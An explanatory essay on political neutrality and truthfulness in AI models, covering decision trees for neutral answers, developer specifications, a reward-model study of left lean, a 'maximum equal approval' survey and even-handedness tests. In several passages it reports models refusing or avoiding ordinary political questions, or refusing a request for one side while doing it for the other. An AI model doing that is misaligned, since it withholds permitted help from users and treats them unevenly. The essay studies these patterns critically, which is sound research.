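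Labelling a bias doesn't correct it. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew the models were biased. Neutrality through diversity depends on users to compare systems and work out which is right, and it can give misinformation a wider audience.

Fisher and colleagues themselves warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer pursuing neutrality may have to include lower-quality information, even misinformation. This conflict with truthfulness arises if neutrality means giving each viewpoint equal space, but not if it means holding each viewpoint's sources to the same standard, which may leave one side with fewer sources.

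### A test of models from early 2025

Fisher and colleagues tested ten models in early 2025 to see which approximations they were already using. All ten are now well out of date, so the results describe models from that period. The researchers chose a desired response for each type of question, mostly by following their tree. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model and one of the ten tested, then labelled the technique in each answer. Two people checked a sample of 15 answers for each type of question and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75% of the time on average.

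| Questions | Desired response | GPT-4o gave it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it | People agreed with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 on how to vote | Direct answer | 88.6% | 93.2% | 93% |
| 48 on universal rights | Direct answer | 64.6% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 30 harmful questions | Refusal | 100% | 93.3% | 90% |
| 150 on political opinions | Reasonable pluralism | 99.3% | 98.0% | 84% |
| 17 conspiracy theories, asked about in good faith | Reasonable pluralism | 82.4% | 29.4% | 74% |

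The researchers also asked for political opinions from a Republican or Democratic viewpoint, and asked about the conspiracy theories in bad faith.

GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers on political opinions, and the human checkers mostly agreed with the labels. But the label means only that an answer contained several viewpoints, so an answer could receive it even if it gave one side three strong arguments and the other a single weak one, or got the facts wrong.

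The results for universal rights are less reliable, because the people checking GPT-4o's labels agreed with only half of them on this topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%, and Fisher and colleagues call it the most cautious of the four models they discuss in detail. But Claude was probably not wrong to present several views. The questions came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes rights to own property and to take paid holidays, and people debate how far those rights should go. By requiring direct answers, the researchers made the declaration's values part of their standard of neutrality.

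Stanford HAI reports that open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, showed more political bias overall than closed ones. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in 20.8% of its answers on political opinions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%. But on universal rights, two closed Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, did so in 16.7% and 18.8% of their answers, while the open models OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 never did.

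Newer models have sometimes behaved differently. Brookings later gave chatbots two political quizzes, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused none of Fisher and colleagues' questions on political opinions. The developers may have made their models more cautious, but the tests also differed. A model that will discuss several views of a policy may still refuse to pick an answer in a quiz.

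## Can a model be truthful about facts and neutral about values?

Truthfulness and neutrality would seldom conflict if they applied to different questions. A model would then answer factual questions as plainly as the evidence allows, saying, for example, that people are causing climate change. On value questions, such as whether to tax carbon, it would set out the main positions without choosing between them.

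### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, comes close to this division between facts and values. On political topics, Claude should "maintain factual accuracy and comprehensiveness", generally avoid offering unsolicited opinions, and try to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

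That last phrase separates settled questions from unsettled ones, not facts from values. Claude should present several views on whether a minimum wage reduces employment, a factual question on which economists disagree, but it need not do so on whether slavery was wrong. This is more sensible than separating questions purely by fact and value, since a model can't plainly state a fact that nobody has established. But the rule depends on whose consensus counts. If public disagreement were enough to make a question unsettled, the rule would lead to false balance on climate change, as Fisher and colleagues' decision tree does.

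Anthropic's other rules suggest it means agreement among people who know the evidence. Claude must not create false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". This rule is close to the broad truthfulness that Evans and colleagues thought too vague to enforce. Anthropic also considers it dishonest for Claude to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves the same purpose for OpenAI's models. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists rules with titles such as "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Do not lie". The titles suggest a similar division, but they don't settle how to treat a question that mixes facts with values.

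Both companies let customers change much of this behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can override most of its guidelines. Anthropic has Claude give balanced perspectives by default. A business that builds a product on Claude can turn this off, for example to help students practise debating, but it can't have Claude deceive users with false information.

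### Are facts and values separable?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that facts and values are entangled. Calling a teacher "cruel", to use one of his examples, both describes the teacher's behaviour and condemns it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* applies Putnam's point to AI. People's values affect which sources and methods they find credible, and learning what a policy does can change their values. The researchers suspect that most disputes about facts are really about where the facts come from and how to interpret them.

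The lead researcher, Jonathan Stray, had already argued in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that telling a model to "just present the facts" doesn't explain what it should do, because someone has to decide which facts are important. Stray points out that even the most biased news outlets rarely lie outright, since they can mislead by choosing which facts to report. Some apparent facts also depend on political decisions. Google Maps shows different borders in different countries, and Stray cites research in which language models gave different answers about who owns Nagorno-Karabakh depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

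Values also affect how much evidence is enough to support a claim. How much evidence a model should have before calling a pesticide safe depends on how bad a mistake would be, and a farmer and a parent may disagree about that.

These examples show that many questions mix facts and values, but they don't show that the two are inseparable. If a user asks whether the minimum wage has failed, the model can report what economists have found about jobs and pay, say how uncertain the findings are, and leave the user to decide whether the gains are worth the losses. It can give the pesticide's estimated risk instead of calling the pesticide safe. It can also say who controls Nagorno-Karabakh and which governments recognise which claim, and give the same answer in both languages. Putnam himself accepted some distinction between facts and values, though he rejected a strict dichotomy.

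Even after separating facts from values, a model still has to judge which effects to mention. An answer about the minimum wage that covers jobs and pay but not prices is incomplete. This is a reason to select facts by the same rule for each side, but it doesn't make the number of jobs lost a matter of opinion.

### Does training for truth change a model's values?

Even if people can separate facts from values, training a model may not keep them separate. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied this with reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to give high-scoring ones. They used base models of three sizes, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far smaller than today's leading models. They trained each size on four datasets of true and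 false statements: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI models.

Models for each of the 12 combinations of size and dataset then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher on average.

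This does not show that the truth leans left. Many of the statements are value claims, such as that a woman should have the right to choose an abortion. Others contain factual claims that could both be true, such as that investing in clean energy will create jobs and that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. The reward models also leaned left much more strongly on labour unions than on climate change. If they had been favouring true statements, the lean should have been larger on climate change, where the evidence is much more one-sided.

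The lean may have come from true statements in the datasets that favour the left, such as the statement that people are causing global warming. Fulay and colleagues found political content in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of each of the others. They removed it before training, but the lean remained.

Another possibility is that the models learned something about style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could learn to penalise the word. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that looked only at runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, so style may explain that result. It showed no such lean when trained on the other three datasets, though the test could have missed a subtler difference in style. GPT-3.5, an AI model, also wrote the political statements, and it sometimes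 expressed conservative ideas in language more typical of the left.

The most plausible explanation for the rest is that the models learned associations from the text used in their earlier training. If scientific or factual-sounding writing often appeared alongside left-leaning opinions in that text, rewarding one could also reward the other. This would also fit the lean's growth with model size, since larger models learn more associations. But Fulay and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and they leave open whether training for truth shifts a model's politics more than training for anything else. Three existing reward models, trained by other developers on people's preferences, also leaned left.

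The cause of the left-leaning bias in this experiment is unknown, so *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in citing it as showing that truthfulness training itself causes the bias. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to check a model's answers to value questions after training it on facts.

### Maximum equal approval

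To make that check, developers need a test of whether an answer to a value question is neutral. An obvious test is whether it changes anyone's mind. A developer could run repeated experiments and adjust a model until talking to it no longer affected how people intended to vote.

Stray rejects this test because some facts ought to change people's minds. If a candidate's tax plan would cost far more than voters think, a model that must leave votes unchanged would have to hide the cost, argue against it or lie. Stray discusses a 2024 experiment in which talking to several models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. He argues that this shift alone doesn't show bias, because it might be legitimate if good arguments caused it, though not if the models left out important information.

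Stray proposes maximum equal approval instead. The neutral answer is the one that opposing sides approve of equally, at the highest level they can both reach. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with all of it. Stray would ask people on each side whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, an idea he takes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* turns this into a formula. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

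y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

The definition needs both the frontier and the gap. An answer that everybody hated would have a gap of zero, so it would count as neutral if the definition left out the frontier. The gap is needed to rule out an answer that pleased one side and angered the other, which could otherwise qualify.

To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 value issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they adapted ten questions from posts on Reddit, a discussion site, with tones ranging from neutral to angry. They collected eight answers to each question, making 1,600 in all. Five were leading models' ordinary answers at the time. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Two of these each took one side, and the third was balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434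 American participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it.

| Answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval | Share of issues on which it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
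| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The balanced answer is the most neutral of the eight. Grok's default has the same gap of only 0.01, but both sides prefer the balanced answer, so Grok's is not on the frontier. GPT's default is on the frontier for these averages, because no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other, but its gap is 0.12. (The researchers made this comparison separately for each issue to get the last column.) Grok's gap is small partly because its answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and more to conservatives on deportation, and these differences offset each other in the average.

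Balanced answers lost surprisingly little approval, on average less than 10% compared with answers that took people's own side. When people were asked whether the answer was fair, the loss was 2% or less. But approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. The researchers attribute these large losses to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

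The study shows that a simple format can win approval from both sides of a value dispute, at least in the United States. It doesn't show that the balanced answer was the best possible, because it compared only eight answers to each question.

### Approval is not truth

The main limit of this approach is that people can approve of a false or misleading answer. The researchers deliberately left out factual disputes, so their results can't show how maximum equal approval would work on them. They asked about carbon taxes, but not about whether the climate is changing.

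Maximum equal approval could reward false balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain statement that people are causing climate change won approval of 0.85 from one side and 0.35 from the other, while a vague answer about an ongoing debate won 0.55 from both. Neither answer has higher approval from both sides, so both could be on the frontier, and the rule would choose the vague one because both sides approve of it equally.

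A model can be neutral on a value question and still be untruthful, because good answers to value questions contain facts. A balanced answer on the carbon tax might exaggerate both the job losses and the cut in emissions, and both sides might still like it.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* replies that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side and to weak arguments for their own, so answers with the strongest fair arguments should do best. The researchers therefore expect their rule to push models towards factual accuracy. They cite research in which partisan motives helped ordinary people check facts, but leave testing the prediction for AI answers to future work.

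The reply is plausible when each side knows enough to catch the other's errors, but it fails when both sides share a false belief. It also depends on people punishing misleading claims more than true but unwelcome ones. This is doubtful, because the researchers themselves cite evidence that people with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them.

The method for deciding which positions count as sides creates a similar difficulty. The researchers suggest including a position when enough people hold it, not when the arguments for it are good. With four sides, for instance, any quarter of the population whose views are similar enough would get one. This is a reasonable way to divide space among values, but the number of people who blame the sun for global warming is not evidence of whether the sun is responsible. Stray even suggests that a model should perhaps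 give the best arguments for a flat Earth to a user who believes in one, in the hope that the user will find the arguments for a round Earth more convincing.

A developer could avoid much of this by first discarding inaccurate or misleading answers and then choosing among the rest by equal approval. On the climate question, that might leave only answers that one side dislikes. This method would also bring back the problem of who decides what is accurate.

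### Equal standards instead of equal approval

Anthropic wants people of all political views to see Claude as fair, and wants that perception to be accurate. Surveys can measure the perception, but to judge whether it is accurate, testers need to know whether the model applies the same standards to each side.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) define even-handedness as applying comparable standards of accuracy, charity, helpfulness and scrutiny to competing views. They described imaginary violations of international law, such as war crimes, and asked models to classify them, rate their severity, or defend one of the countries involved. They then swapped the countries, kept everything else the same, and asked again. An even-handed model should have given equivalent answers.

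An AI judge scored the difference in treatment from 0 to 15 for 5,600 pairs of prompts. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, less evenly than fictional countries or uncontested pairs such as France and Germany, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Some of this gap arose because models refused a task for one country and performed it for the other.

Surveys of approval can easily miss this kind of double standard, because a person who reads only one answer might find it reasonable and can't compare it with the answer about the other side. Phan and colleagues give the example of GPT-5.5, which wrote a detailed critique of Christianity but declined the same request about Islam.

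The researchers tested models on 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, using two scores. One measures whether a model's tone and framing are consistent across a pair, and the other measures whether it gives substantial help with both requests. A model that hedged on everything would score well on tone but badly on help. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, the tone score rose and the help score fell by about the same amount.

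Similar models can be judged differently depending on whether the standard is equal treatment or equal approval. Among the seven leading models that Phan and colleagues tested, a version of Grok 4.1 scored highest for both tone and help, though it scored only 47.4% for tone. In the approval study, another version of Grok 4.1 did not give the most neutral default answers on any issue.

Anthropic has a similar test. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Such tests usually rely on AI judges, which can disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but never engaged with the request.

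Treating two sides equally is also different from holding them to the same standard of evidence. In the test with swapped countries, the facts are identical, so the same standard should produce matching answers. Socialism and capitalism have different histories, so a test that expects matching tone could penalise a model for describing them accurately. Phan and colleagues trained a small model to be more consistent, partly by rewarding answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. They acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. Their scores don't directly measure accuracy, so a model could do well by being equally wrong about both sides.
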